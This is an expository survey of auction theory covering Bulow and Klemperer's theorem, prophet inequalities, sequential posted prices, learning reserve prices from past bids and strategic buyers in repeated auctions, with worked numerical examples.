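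Among these must-sell auctions with n + 1 bidders, the second-price auction earns the most. Expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value, and when bidders are alike and the prior is regular, the highest bidder also has the highest virtual value. In another must-sell auction, the seller runs the optimal auction with the first n bidders and, if none of them wins, gives the item to the last bidder for free. The last bidder's report affects neither her chance of winning nor her payment, and the others face the same rules as before, so no one gains by misreporting. This auction always sells the item and earns exactly the optimal revenue from n bidders, so the second-price auction with n + 1 bidders must earn at least as much.

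Values uniform on [0,1] confirm the result:

| Original bidders | No reserve | Optimal reserve | One more bidder, no reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 17/32 | 3/5 |
| 10 | 0.8182 | 0.8183 | 0.8333 |

With ten bidders, the reserve adds about 0.0001 to revenue and an eleventh bidder adds about 0.015.

Bulow and Klemperer's theorem also limits how much revenue a seller can lose by not setting a reserve when no extra bidder is available. If n bidders' values come from the same distribution, losing one bidder reduces the optimal revenue by at most a fraction 1/n, because the seller could replace her with an imaginary bidder, run the n-bidder auction and forgo only the imaginary bidder's payments. By the theorem, a second-price auction with n bidders and no reserve earns at least as much as the optimal auction with n − 1. The second-price auction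 therefore earns at least 1 − 1/n of the optimal revenue with n bidders, which is 50 percent with two bidders and 90 percent with ten.

For two bidders, Hartline reports that the second-price auction has a higher guarantee, 71.5 percent, when the hazard rate, f(v)/(1 − F(v)), never falls as v rises. Uniform, normal and exponential priors meet this condition, and no auction designed without the prior can guarantee more under it. If the priors need only be regular, the second-price auction is not quite the best. In 2026 Anunrojwong found an auction that guarantees 52.5 percent without using the prior, and no such auction can guarantee more than 55.6 percent.

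### Unlike bidders and wider settings

If the seller has k identical units and the bidders are alike and each want one, the same conclusion holds with k extra bidders. Hartline and Roughgarden allowed priors to differ between bidders, while keeping their values independent. In their model, each bidder has one private value for being served, and feasibility rules determine which groups the seller can serve together. If the seller can serve a group, it can also serve any part of that group. For example, each bidder may want a particular set of licences, and no two winners can share a licence. The VCG auction replaces the second-price auction.

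If every bidder's value distribution has a nondecreasing hazard rate, the VCG auction with a monopoly reserve for each bidder earns at least 50 percent of the optimal revenue. If the seller instead recruits a duplicate of every bidder and uses no reserves, the auction earns at least 33 percent of the optimal revenue from the original bidders. Each duplicate's value is drawn independently from the same distribution as the original's, and the seller can serve only one of the pair. Neither bound can be improved, and regularity alone would not guarantee any fixed share of the optimum.

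Regularity is enough in matroid settings, where the seller can find the best group by considering bidders from highest value to lowest and accepting each one who can be served alongside those already accepted. These settings include sales of one item or of k identical units. Monopoly reserves again guarantee 50 percent, and the guarantee from duplicate bidders rises from 33 to 50 percent.

A seller may find it hard to recruit a duplicate of every bidder. Feng and Jin studied single-item sales in which the seller adds only one, a copy of whichever bidder would raise revenue most. Under regular priors, this secures at least 38.17 percent of the optimal auction's revenue, and the true worst-case share is no higher than 63.65 percent. Adding this bidder always earns the seller at least as much as setting the best common reserve for the original bidders. Feng and Jin therefore suggest that the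 common reserve may be a more natural benchmark for Bulow and Klemperer's theorem than the optimal auction, since the two coincide when bidders are alike. Their result also covers irregular priors for which the average virtual value of all types up to v never falls as v rises.

### When the extra bidder does not help

If the prior is unrestricted, adding one bidder gives no guarantee on revenue relative to the optimal auction. Suppose each bidder has a value near 100 with probability 1/10 and near zero otherwise. A seller who offers a single bidder a price near 100 earns about 10 on average. An auction with two bidders and no reserve earns only about 1, because the price is high only when both bidders have high values. The seller would need five extra bidders, or six in total, to earn more than by posting the price to one.

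*Lower Bounds on Revenue of Approximately Optimal Auctions* (2012) gives a guarantee that doesn't require regularity. A seller who recruits a second full set of bidders earns at least 2/e, or about 74 percent, of the geometric mean of the original bidders' highest value. But this benchmark gives little weight to rare high values. If the low value in the example were 1 instead of almost zero, the geometric mean for a single buyer would be about 1.6, far below the 10 that the seller would earn on average by charging 100.

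The theorem also assumes that adding a bidder costs nothing. Suppose values are uniform on [0,1] and preparing a bid costs 0.1, which each bidder must spend before learning her value. Without a reserve, each of two bidders expects to gain 1/6 before subtracting this cost, so both take part. If a third joined, each would expect only 1/12, less than the cost, so the third stays away and the seller expects to earn 1/3 instead of the 1/2 that three bidders would bring.

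A reserve of 1/2 would reduce revenue to 1/4. Two bidders would then expect 1/12 each, so only one would enter. Costly entry therefore weakens the case for relying on a new bidder, but it can also weaken the case for a reserve.

A new bidder may also be too weak to matter. Adding a second large firm to the two-firm example raises revenue without a reserve from 0.417 to 0.792, well above the optimal auction's 0.646. Adding a second small firm raises it only to 0.583, less than separate reserves earn from the original two. In an extreme case, the seller knows that one bidder values the item at 10 and that every possible entrant values it below 1. The seller can earn 10 by setting a price of 10, but would earn less than 1 from a second-price auction without a reserve, however many entrants joined.

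### What a 50 percent guarantee is worth

Hartline admitted in 2010 that a seller might be discouraged by an elegant auction that guarantees only half the optimal profit. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) makes a similar complaint about welfare guarantees in automated bidding for advertisements, calling a factor of 2 "hardly reassuring" when billions of dollars are at stake.

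A seller who cares about the last 5 percent can also object that a guarantee of 50 percent does not help to choose between auctions that perform well above it. For the two firms, a second level of reserves raises revenue by 2.5 percent, or $25 million on a sale of $1 billion. Worst-case guarantees do not show whether a particular seller would gain that much or nothing.

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen reply that the missing half was never available, because nobody can run the benchmark. This is a strong answer when the benchmark is a VCG auction that requires a million reports from every bidder. It is weaker for one item, where a seller who knows the priors can compute and run Myerson's auction. The obstacles there are that the seller may have poor information, which is Wilson's criticism, and that bidders object to losing to a lower bid. But poor information can make the optimal auction risky.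 *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* (2026) gives an example in which switching from a second-price auction to Myerson's lowers the seller's worst-case revenue.

Defenders also argue that typical performance is much better than the worst case. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen suggest that an auction with a 50 percent guarantee might well earn 90 percent of the benchmark on typical inputs. The two firms fit this pattern, but one example can't show what is typical. Hartline advises simulating both the simple auction and the seller's own design and using whichever does better, which preserves the guarantee. But a simulation needs a prior, and the lack of a reliable prior was one of the main reasons for choosing a simple auction.

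Roughgarden's *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms* mentions large markets as a possible way to get guarantees closer to 100 percent. *Optimal Pricing For MHR and λ-Regular Distributions* (2018) shows that when bidders are alike and the hazard rate never falls, the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of bidders grows, even if the seller knows only the expected second-highest bid. Size alone does not help when bidders belong to very different groups. *Anonymous Pricing in Large Markets* (2026) constructs a large market in which a few buyers might pay a very high price and many others would pay a low one. Charging the groups different prices in this market earns nearly twice as much as any single price.

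Defenders also argue that ratios show which features of an auction matter. Hartline reasons that a feature is probably a detail if auctions without it still achieve a good share of the optimum. This reasoning works well for reserves, since the results show that bidders who differ from one another may need different reserves and that monopoly prices are a poor choice under irregular priors.

Competition between bidders can matter far more than the reserve price. With ten bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], replacing the auction with the best single posted price reduces revenue by about 13 percent, while dropping the reserve reduces it by about 0.01 percent. A seller who relied only on the 50 percent guarantee would miss this difference. Posted prices can also secure half the optimum, which led Hartline to conclude, by the same reasoning, that competition is not very important.

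Measuring performance by a ratio is open to dispute, because other measures lead to different advice. Suppose a seller knows only that a buyer's value is between 1 and 100. To maximise the lowest possible revenue, the seller should charge 1. To minimise the largest expected loss, the seller should draw a price at random between about 37 and 100, which keeps the expected loss below 37 but earns nothing from a buyer worth 30. To guarantee the largest share of the buyer's value, the seller should randomise over the whole range. This earns about 18 percent of that value on average, whatever it is, but the expected loss can reach 82. Hartline compares a loss measured as a share to the percentage commission that a website or estate agent charges for a convenient service. The comparison is reasonable for a platform that uses one format for sales of every size. A government selling one large item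 has a fixed sum at stake, and should calculate what each format would earn under the few priors it finds plausible.

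## Posted prices offered to one buyer at a time

The auctions described so far all start by collecting bids. A seller can instead make take-it-or-leave-it offers. In sequential posted pricing, the seller offers a price to one buyer at a time and stops when somebody accepts.

Suppose two buyers have values uniform on [0,1] and the seller offers both the same price p. The item sells unless both values are below p, so average revenue is p(1 − p²). The maximum is about 0.385, at p = 1/√3, or about 0.577. Myerson's optimal auction earns 5/12, so the single price earns 92 percent of the optimum. Two different prices do slightly better. The last buyer should face the monopoly price of 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. Since the seller can still expect 1/4 if the first buyer refuses, the best opening price is 5/8. Together these prices earn about 0.391, or 94 percent of the optimum.

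Chawla, Hartline and colleagues (2009), in *Multi-parameter Mechanism Design and Sequential Posted Pricing*, give several reasons a seller might accept this loss. A buyer needs no strategy, because she does best to accept any price up to her value. She does not have to work out or reveal her exact value, and she learns at once whether she has the item. Collusion is also harder, because one buyer can help another only by refusing an offer she would rather accept.

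Buyers who can pay each other may still collude. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, two conference guests each value a hotel room at between $100 and $200. The organisers offer the first guest the room for $150 and, if she refuses, offer it to the second for $100. This earns $125 on average, against $133 for the optimal auction. If the guests value the room at $160 and $180, the first gains $10 by accepting. If she refuses, the second gains $80, so he could pay her $20 to refuse and both would be better off.

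### The prophet inequality

The worst-case loss from posted prices follows from a problem about gambling. A gambler sees n prizes one at a time in a fixed order. She knows each prize's distribution, and the prizes are independent, but she sees a prize's size only when it comes up. She must then either take it and stop or give it up for good. A prophet who could see every prize in advance would take the largest. Krengel and Sucheston showed in 1977 that the gambler can always achieve an average reward at least half as large as the prophet's, and Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that she can do this by setting a single threshold in advance and taking the first prize that exceeds it.

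To prove this, let M be the expected size of the largest prize, and let the gambler take the first prize worth at least τ. Let p be the probability that she takes a prize. Her reward is τ, which she receives with probability p, plus any amount by which her prize exceeds τ.

She comes away with nothing with probability 1 − p, so she reaches each prize still free to take it with at least that probability. Whether she reaches a prize does not depend on its size. Her average excess is therefore at least (1 − p) times the sum of every prize's average excess over τ. That sum is at least the average excess of the largest prize, which is at least M − τ. Her total reward is then at least

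pτ + (1 − p)(M − τ).

This equals M/2 if τ = M/2, whatever p is, or if she chooses τ so that p = 1/2, as Samuel-Cahn did.

If the prizes are buyers' values and the threshold is a price, then pτ is the seller's revenue and the remaining term is a lower bound on the buyers' combined utility. Revenue is high if the item is likely to sell, and otherwise most buyers get a chance to buy. A price of half the expected highest value therefore guarantees at least half the maximum welfare. With two buyers whose values are uniform on [0,1], this price is 1/3 and achieves 89 percent of the maximum. *Prophet Inequalities Made Easy* (2016) extends the argument to sales of many items, using prices that also balance revenue against buyers' utility.

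No rule can guarantee the gambler more than half of what the prophet earns on average. Suppose the first prize is always 1, and the second is 100 with probability 1 percent and otherwise nothing. The gambler earns 1 on average whether she takes the first prize or waits. The prophet earns 1.99 on average, because he takes the 100 when it comes and the 1 otherwise. If the second prize is instead 1/ε with probability ε, the gambler still averages 1 and the prophet averages 2 − ε, so the gambler's share approaches half as ε shrinks.

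### From a stopping rule to prices

To secure revenue rather than welfare, the seller sets a threshold on virtual values instead of values. The optimal auction's revenue is the expected highest virtual value, counting negative ones as zero, so virtual values take the place of the gambler's prizes. Under the gambler's rule, the seller sells to the first buyer whose virtual value is at least some number t. With a regular prior, buyer i meets this threshold exactly when her value is at least φᵢ⁻¹(t), the value at which her virtual value equals t, so the seller can post that amount as her price. Because revenue again equals, on average, the virtual value of the buyer who purchases, setting t at half the optimal revenue secures at least half of it.

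For the two uniform buyers, t is 5/24 and the price is about 0.604, which earns 0.384 on average, almost as much as the best single price. *Pricing Social Goods* (2017) describes the version in which the item sells exactly half the time. That version has the same guarantee, but in this example its price is 0.707 and it earns less, 0.354, or 85 percent of the optimum.

A seller who knows the order of the buyers can find the best prices by working backwards from the last one. As *Beyond Worst-Case Online Algorithms via Input Subsampling* (2026) explains, each buyer's virtual-value threshold should equal the revenue the seller expects from later buyers. This gives the prices of 5/8 and 1/2 in the opening example.

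*Posted Pricing and Competition in Large Markets* (2025) credits earlier work with showing that the translation also works in reverse, so a guarantee for either problem carries over to the other. Any improvement in the gambler's guaranteed share therefore improves the seller's as well.

### The order of the buyers

If the gambler sees the risky prize before the certain one, she does as well as the prophet, because she can take the 100 if it comes and the 1 if it doesn't.

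The same effect appears with the small and large firms, whose values are uniform on [0,1] and [0,2]. If the seller must approach the small firm first, the best prices are 0.75 and then 1, which earn 0.5625, or 87 percent of the optimum. If the large firm comes first, the best prices are 1.125 and then 0.5, which earn 0.633, or 98 percent of the optimum. This is slightly more than the 0.625 from a second-price auction with monopoly reserves. The seller can ask the large firm for more than its monopoly price of 1 because the seller can still try the small firm if the large firm refuses.

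*Prophet Secretary* (Esfandiari and colleagues, 2015) introduced the case where buyers arrive in random order and proved a guarantee of 63 percent of the prophet's reward. By 2025 the guarantee had reached 68.8 percent, and *Breaking 0.70 in Prophet Secretary Using Only the Mean* (Li, 2026) raised it to 70.05 percent. If the seller chooses the order, the best guarantee is 74.5 percent, from *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (Peng and Tang, 2026).

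| Order of buyers | Best guarantee so far | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 50% | 50% |
| Random | 70.05% | 72.35% |
| Chosen by the seller | 74.50% | 74.54% |
| Any order, identical priors | 74.54% | 74.54% |

When the seller has the same prior for every buyer, choosing their order gains nothing, so no method of ordering can guarantee more than 74.54 percent.

### Random arrival times

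In earlier methods for a chosen order, the seller approached buyers from the highest threshold down. In 2022 Peng and Tang instead had the seller draw a random arrival time for each buyer and make offers in order of those times. In the 2026 version, the distribution of arrival times differs from buyer to buyer, and some buyers may never arrive. Each buyer also has her own threshold, which is lower the later she arrives.

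Peng and Tang choose the times and thresholds so that a buyer with any given value wins with exactly 74.5 percent of the probability that this value is the highest. For example, if a value of 0.8 is the highest 60 percent of the time, a buyer with that value wins 44.7 percent of the time. If this holds for every buyer and value, the average reward is 74.5 percent of the prophet's. Each buyer can arrive only once, so the target share cannot be so high that some buyer would have to arrive with a probability above 1.

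The solution depends on a schedule that sets how early each buyer gets her chances of winning, and the same schedule must work for every set of priors. Peng and Tang derived a first version by requiring any buyer who rarely has the highest value to face the same thresholds as in a sale to many identical buyers. That version guarantees 73.89 percent.

The first version cannot reach 74.5 percent because it gives some buyers their chances too late. These buyers rarely have the highest value when that value is large but always have it when it is small. AI systems found an adjusted schedule, specified by 69 integers, that moves some chances of winning to other times. They also produced its analysis and the computer-assisted certificate that completes the proof. The guarantee is rigorous, but Peng and Tang write that they do not yet understand conceptually why the adjusted schedule works.

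The seller does not have to randomise the order of buyers, since at least one fixed order does as well as the average over random ones. However, Peng and Tang note that finding the best order is NP-hard even when each buyer has only three possible values, so no known method is fast on every large case.

### Several winners

When a seller can serve several buyers, an early sale may block a better one later. Chawla and colleagues propose that the seller offer each buyer a price she would accept with the same probability that she would win in Myerson's auction, starting with the highest price. If no sale blocked another, these prices would earn at least the optimal revenue. In matroid settings, such as sales of identical units, blocking loses no more revenue than the seller collects, so the seller earns at least half the optimal revenue.

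With k identical units, the guarantee rises to 63 percent. It falls to a third if each buyer wants a fixed bundle of at most two items, such as a flight with one connection. If buyers arrive in an arbitrary order, suitable prices for k units still guarantee half.

Guarantees of this kind fail if the only requirement is that a seller who can serve a group can also serve any part of it. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of three buyers, and the seller can serve buyers from only one group. Each buyer's value is 1 with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise. A prophet picks the best group and earns about 2.6 on average. The seller's first sale commits her to that buyer's group. She can expect at most 0.2 from its other two members, so she earns at most 1.2 on average. With more and larger groups, the gap grows without limit.

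Zhang (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Downward-Closed Prophet and Secretary Problems*, established how fast it grows with the number of buyers n. Up to a constant factor, the prophet's advantage in the hardest cases is:

- log²n/log log n for a worst-case order
- log n for a random order
- log n/log log n for an order the seller chooses

The ranking fits the principle of dealing with the largest possible gains first, which Rubinstein and Singla proposed in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026). Zhang worked extensively with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 on the results and verified the proofs.

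These rates are of little use for setting prices in a particular sale. For 1,000 buyers in a chosen order, the constants in Zhang's proof guarantee only 1/127 of the prophet's reward.

### Sellers who know only an average

The proof of the prophet inequality uses only the expected value of the largest prize. A seller who knows this number can therefore set a price that achieves half the maximum welfare without knowing any of the priors. In *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) investigated how much more than half a seller can achieve with this number alone when buyers are alike or arrive in random order.

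Their threshold falls as the sale goes on. In the simplest version, it falls in a straight line from the expected maximum to zero, so halfway through the sale the seller accepts any value above half the expected maximum. With identical priors, this guarantees at least 69.06 percent of the prophet's reward. A better curve guarantees 74.19 percent, close to the 74.54 percent available to a seller who knows the whole prior. The curve for buyers who arrive in random order guarantees 69.02 percent, which exceeded the best guarantee then proved for a seller who knows all the priors.

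Li improved on this by adding a condition for the first 84 percent of the sale, when the seller accepts a value only if it beats the threshold and is the highest so far. This helps when many buyers share the same middling value. On its own, a falling threshold eventually drops below that value, and the next such buyer takes the item, possibly just before a rare high value appears. With Li's condition, the seller often keeps waiting because an earlier buyer usually had the same value.

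A seller who only posts prices cannot follow Li's rule directly, because a refusal does not reveal the buyer's value. She can still match the rule's guarantee if she knows the priors. When values are independent, past values give no information about later ones, so the best price depends only on which buyers are left. If prices fall over time, buyers who can choose when to arrive have a reason to wait.

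Knowing only the average of a buyer's value is not enough to guarantee revenue, because the seller needs the prior to turn a virtual value into a price. Suppose the average is 1. If the value is always 1, the seller should charge 1, and a price of 100 earns nothing. If the value is 100 with probability 1 percent and zero otherwise, a price of 1 earns an expected 0.01, while a price of 100 earns an expected 1.

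### When the seller misjudges demand

Competing bids in an auction can raise a price that the seller set too low. Suppose the seller believes that two buyers' values are uniform on [0,1] when they are really uniform on [0,2]. The single posted price of 0.577 then earns 0.529, or 64 percent of the true optimum. A second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, based on the same mistaken belief, earns 0.75, or 90 percent. If the values are really uniform on [0,1/2], neither the posted price nor the auction produces a sale.

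Small errors in the seller's priors can also weaken the guarantees. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier result for n buyers with identical priors and values between 0 and 1. If the priors are wrong by at most δ, the guaranteed share falls by up to 5nδ divided by the expected highest value. For ten buyers with values uniform on [0,1] and an error of 0.01, that could reduce the guarantee from about 75 percent to 20 percent. This is an upper bound, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

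A more serious mistake is to treat values as independent when they are correlated. *Sequential Posted Price Mechanisms with Correlated Valuations* (2015) proves that with correlated values, posted prices guarantee no fixed share of the revenue from the best truthful auction, even with two buyers. Suppose both buyers have the same value, which is at least z with probability 1/z for every z from 1 to 100. A second-price auction collects the full value, about 5.6 on average. Posted prices earn at most 1.99, by asking the first buyer for 100 and, if refused, the second for 1. If the upper limit is a million, the auction earns about 14.8, while posted prices still earn less than 2. The auction does better because the losing bid reveals the winner's exact value, while a refused offer shows only that the value is below the price.

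## Setting prices from past bids

In practice a seller has to estimate the prior from buyers' past behavior. *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Cole and Roughgarden, 2015) models a seller who has s past values for each bidder, drawn independently from that bidder's prior, and knows little else about the prior. These samples could be bids from past second-price auctions of similar items. The seller uses them to choose the next auction. The benchmark is still the revenue of Myerson's auction for the true prior, and the seller's revenue is averaged over both the samples and the bidders' values in the next auction.

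### One past value

A seller with one buyer and a single sample can use yesterday's value as today's price. If the prior is regular, this earns at least half as much on average as the monopoly price. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and colleagues (2018), in *Are Two (Samples) Really Better Than One?*, credit the result to Dhangwatnotai, Roughgarden and Yan, who derived it from Bulow and Klemperer's theorem. By that theorem, a second-price auction with two bidders and no reserve earns at least as much as the monopoly price earns from one. Each bidder in the auction in effect faces the other's bid as a take-it-or-leave-it price, so each contributes half the revenue on average. A buyer who faces yesterday's value as a price is in the same position as one of those bidders.

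For the uniform prior on [0,1], the sample price earns 1/6, which is half of the 1/3 that the two-bidder auction earns and two-thirds of the 1/4 that the monopoly price earns.

The revenue curve used for ironing, which plots the revenue from each price against the chance of a sale at that price, gives the same bound. If the price is a value drawn at random from the prior, its chance of a sale is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average revenue is the area under the curve. When the prior is regular, the curve never falls below a straight line between two of its points, so the area under it contains a triangle with a base of 1 and the same height as the curve's peak. That height is the optimal revenue, so the average revenue is at least half the optimum.

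Some regular priors have revenue curves very close to a triangle, and Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden (2014) proved in *Making the Most of Your Samples* that no fixed rule for turning one sample into a price can guarantee more than half the optimum. *Randomization beats Second Price as a Prior-Independent Auction* (2015) presents a rule that sometimes adjusts the sample at random before posting it, with a proven guarantee that exceeds half by five billionths. The guarantee improves more if the hazard rate never falls, which means the tail is no heavier than an exponential one. Charging a fixed fraction of the sample then secures 58.9 percent of the optimum, and no fixed rule can guarantee more than about 68 percent.

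One sample is also useful when there are several buyers. Feng and Jin show that a seller who knows only the highest value from one past sale can offer everyone that price and earn at least half as much as with the best common reserve. If bidders have different but regular value distributions, a seller with one past value from each can guarantee 25 percent of the revenue from Myerson's optimal auction, according to Roughgarden (2014).

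### Rare high values

No number of samples is enough for every prior. Suppose a buyer's value is M with probability 1/M and zero otherwise, so that a price of M earns 1 on average. If M is a million, a seller with 1,000 samples will see only zeros 99.9 percent of the time, and cannot tell from them whether the right price is a million or a billion. Regularity excludes such priors because it limits how much revenue can come from very rare values.

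With more than one sample, a natural rule is to charge the empirical monopoly price, the price that would have earned the most from the past buyers. Suppose their values were 10, 6, 5, 3 and 1. At a price of 5, three of them would have bought, earning the seller 15, more than at any other price. If the highest value had been 40 instead of 10, the rule would have given a price of 40 because of that one buyer.

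This weakness can make extra data harmful. Babaioff and colleagues constructed a regular prior under which every price from 1 to 10 earns 1 on average, and one buyer in ten has a value in a tiny range just above 10. A price sampled from that range loses about half of those buyers and earns about 1/2. With one sample, the price lands there 10 percent of the time, so average revenue is 0.95. With two samples, the rule picks the higher value whenever it is at least twice the lower. It therefore picks a price above 10 whenever the other sample is below 5, which happens 16 percent of the time, and average revenue falls to about 0.917. Across all regular priors, two samples still guarantee more than one in the worst case, at over 50.9 percent of the optimal revenue. Babaioff and colleagues left open whether every further sample raises this guarantee.

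The usual guard is to consider only prices that a minimum share of past buyers would have accepted. In the example with the value of 40, requiring at least two buyers in five to accept brings the price back to 5. If the hazard rate never falls, the minimum can be 1/e, or about 37 percent, because the item always sells at least that often at the monopoly price. Under other regular priors, it may sell much less often at that price, so the seller needs a lower minimum. Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, warn that without any guard, revenue may never approach the optimum, and that a guard meant for a different family of priors can make learning far slower.

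Their method does not require the seller to know the family of distributions that bids come from. It lowers the estimated chance of a sale at each price by roughly the likely error in the estimate, then computes the best auction for the lowered estimates. If 500 of 1,000 past buyers would have accepted a price, the likely error is about 16 buyers, or 3 percent of the 500. If only two would have accepted, the likely error is about 1.4 buyers, or 71 percent of the two. The full formula also includes a logarithmic factor. A high price that only two past buyers would have accepted therefore loses most of its estimated revenue.

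### How much data a seller needs

The table shows how many samples a seller needs to earn at least a share 1 − ε of the optimal revenue, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues found the growth rate for one buyer, and Guo and colleagues found it for n bidders with different priors. Each sample for n bidders contains one value from each bidder.

| Prior | Samples for one buyer | Samples for n unlike bidders |
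|---|---|---|
| Regular | 1/ε³ | n/ε³ |
| Hazard rate never falls | 1/ε^1.5 | n/ε² |
| Any prior on values from 1 to H | H/ε² | nH/ε² |

These formulas omit constants, so they show how the number of bids needed grows, not how many a particular seller must collect. For one buyer, cutting the loss from 10 percent to 1 percent takes about 1,000 times as much data under a general regular prior, and about 32 times as much if the prior's hazard rate never falls.

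The figure of 1/ε^1.5 is surprisingly low, since estimating the revenue from a single price to within a fraction ε takes about 1/ε² samples. Huang and colleagues explain that a seller can choose well between prices without knowing the revenue from any of them. If the sample happens to contain too many low values, the revenue estimates for neighbouring prices all fall together, so their ranking changes little. Revenue also drops quickly on either side of the monopoly price when the hazard rate never falls, so few other prices bring in enough revenue to be mistaken for it.

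A seller who posts prices learns only whether each buyer accepted. *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* (2026) studies how many such answers the seller needs when they also know one past buyer's value. That value narrows the range of prices to search. If it is 10, some price between 0.125 and 4,000 earns 90 percent of the optimal revenue, with probability at least 95 percent. To earn a fraction 1 − ε of the optimal revenue, the seller then needs about 1/ε³ answers under a regular prior, the same as the number of full values they would need. If the prior's hazard rate never falls, the seller needs about 1/ε² answers, compared with about 1/ε^1.5 full values.

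Kleer, van Leeuwaarden and Noordenbos (2026), in *Personalised versus Posted Pricing from Samples*, use a more demanding benchmark, the revenue from charging every buyer her full value. If the hazard rate never falls, the best rule is to charge the average of the n past values, which guarantees a share (n/(n+1))ⁿ⁺¹ of that benchmark. The share is 25 percent with one sample and 35 percent with ten, close to the 37 percent that a seller who knew the prior could guarantee at most. When tails are heavier, the average is no longer the best choice.

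### Bidders with different priors

When bidders are alike, the seller only needs to learn the monopoly price, so the number of samples does not grow with the number of bidders. Cole and Roughgarden proved that it must grow when bidders differ, and that k bidders with different regular priors require at least on the order of k/ε samples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their upper bound was k¹⁰/ε⁷, and Guo and colleagues later proved matching upper and lower bounds of k/ε³.

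The data have to grow because the seller must learn each bidder's virtual values closely enough to compare them with everyone else's. In the hard cases that Guo and colleagues construct, one bidder has a fixed value and wins by default. Each rival has one of two very similar priors, and should beat the default winner only if the rival has the stronger prior and a value in a certain range. A given rival's value falls in that range in only about one auction in n, so the seller must watch n times as many auctions to learn which prior each rival has.

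The relevant count is the number of distinct priors. A seller who can sort a thousand advertisers into five groups of similar firms has five priors to learn. If the seller sorts them wrongly, it again makes the errors that come from treating unlike bidders as alike, and the bounds don't account for that loss.

### Buyers who return

These bounds assume that past bids equal bidders' true values, but a bidder who expects to bid again may bid less now to lower future reserves. The problem is most serious when she has no rivals. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) notes that a fair share of auctions on advertising exchanges have only one bidder, so the reserve is effectively a posted price.

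In one model, a seller offers one item to the same buyer in each of T rounds and announces in advance how each price will depend on the buyer's past answers. Suppose the buyer's value is always 0.8 and the seller searches for it by halving the range, starting with a price of 0.5. If she answers honestly, the price soon settles near 0.8 and she gains almost nothing per round. If she refuses the first offer, she gives up a gain of 0.3 in that round, but the seller concludes that her value is below 0.5 and never charges more than that, so she gains at least 0.3 in every later round.

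Ordinary measures of learning don't count this loss. They compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned given the buyer's actual answers. If she refuses everything above 0.1, the best fixed price in hindsight is 0.1. Amin and colleagues instead measure strategic regret, which is how much less the seller earns than the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer.

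How much the seller can learn depends on the buyer's patience, measured by T_γ, the sum of the weights she puts on all rounds when the first has a weight of 1. If she values each round 1 percent less than the one before, T_γ is at most 100. Amin and colleagues proved that, for every pricing method, some buyer causes a regret of at least T_γ/12. For a fully patient buyer, T_γ equals the number of rounds, T, so the seller can lose an average of at least 1/12 per round, however many rounds there are. With the 1 percent discount, the bound is about 8 over all rounds, which is small over a million sales. Advertisers are often impatient. For example, an advertisement for a new film is worth little long after the release.

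A seller can make lying unprofitable for an impatient buyer. Amin and colleagues' algorithm starts at the highest price and lowers it slightly after each refusal, so a buyer who wants a low price must first give up many purchases. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) shows that prices that only fall can lead to regret on the order of √T even when the buyer is honest. Its algorithm searches faster but repeats every refused price for several rounds. If the buyer values each round 10 percent less than the last, gains that start 20 rounds later are worth only 12 percent as much to her, so a false refusal is rarely profitable. For a given level of patience, the resulting regret is within a factor of about log T of the lowest possible.

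When bidders compete, another remedy is to base each bidder's reserve only on her rivals' past bids. In *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh show that this restores honest bidding and that revenue approaches that of Myerson's auction over time. If the bidders' priors differ, the loss grows with the square of the difference. The method doesn't work with a lone bidder because the seller has no rival bids to learn from.

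*Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2014), an earlier paper by the same economists, suggests that a seller should first check whether there is anything to learn from bids. In its model, a seller who already knows the regular prior does best with a constant reserve. If the seller is unsure whether the items are of high or low type, the reserve can start low and rise permanently once any bid passes a set threshold. In their examples, this earned up to 23 percent more than the best constant reserve. Bidders gain little by staying below the threshold if a rival is likely to pass it anyway.

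Other sellers limit the influence of any one bid. When Yahoo estimated values for an experiment with reserve prices, it left out each auction's highest bid. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh point out that nobody had formally analysed the effect on bidding. *Learning Auctions with Robust Incentive Guarantees* uses differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that changing one person's data hardly changes the result. A bidder then has little to gain from misreporting, but the noise makes the learned prices less exact.

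### Pricing for the worst case

A seller who has few past bids, or whose bid data may be dishonest, can instead list the priors that seem possible and choose the price with the highest worst-case revenue across them. The seller can guarantee some revenue by knowing a buyer's average and maximum value, but not by knowing the average alone. Suppose the buyer's value averages 1/2 and never exceeds 1. For a price p below 1/2, the worst prior puts as much probability as possible just below p and the rest at 1, so the chance of a sale is (1/2 − p)/(1 − p). A price of about 0.29 maximizes the guaranteed revenue, at 0.086. If values are in fact uniform, this price earns 0.207, or 83 percent of the optimum.

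The price is so low because the seller considers only the revenue it guarantees, not what other prices could have earned. Under the prior least favourable to a price of 0.29, a price of 1 would earn 0.29, more than three times as much. Minimising the largest regret, measured here against the best price under each possible prior, takes such losses into account.

*Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (Marla, Xu and Zhou, 2026) applies this approach to auction records that lack bids from anyone who values the item below the reserve. Because those bids are missing, even unlimited data from auctions with a reserve of 1 may not show whether a lower reserve would earn more.

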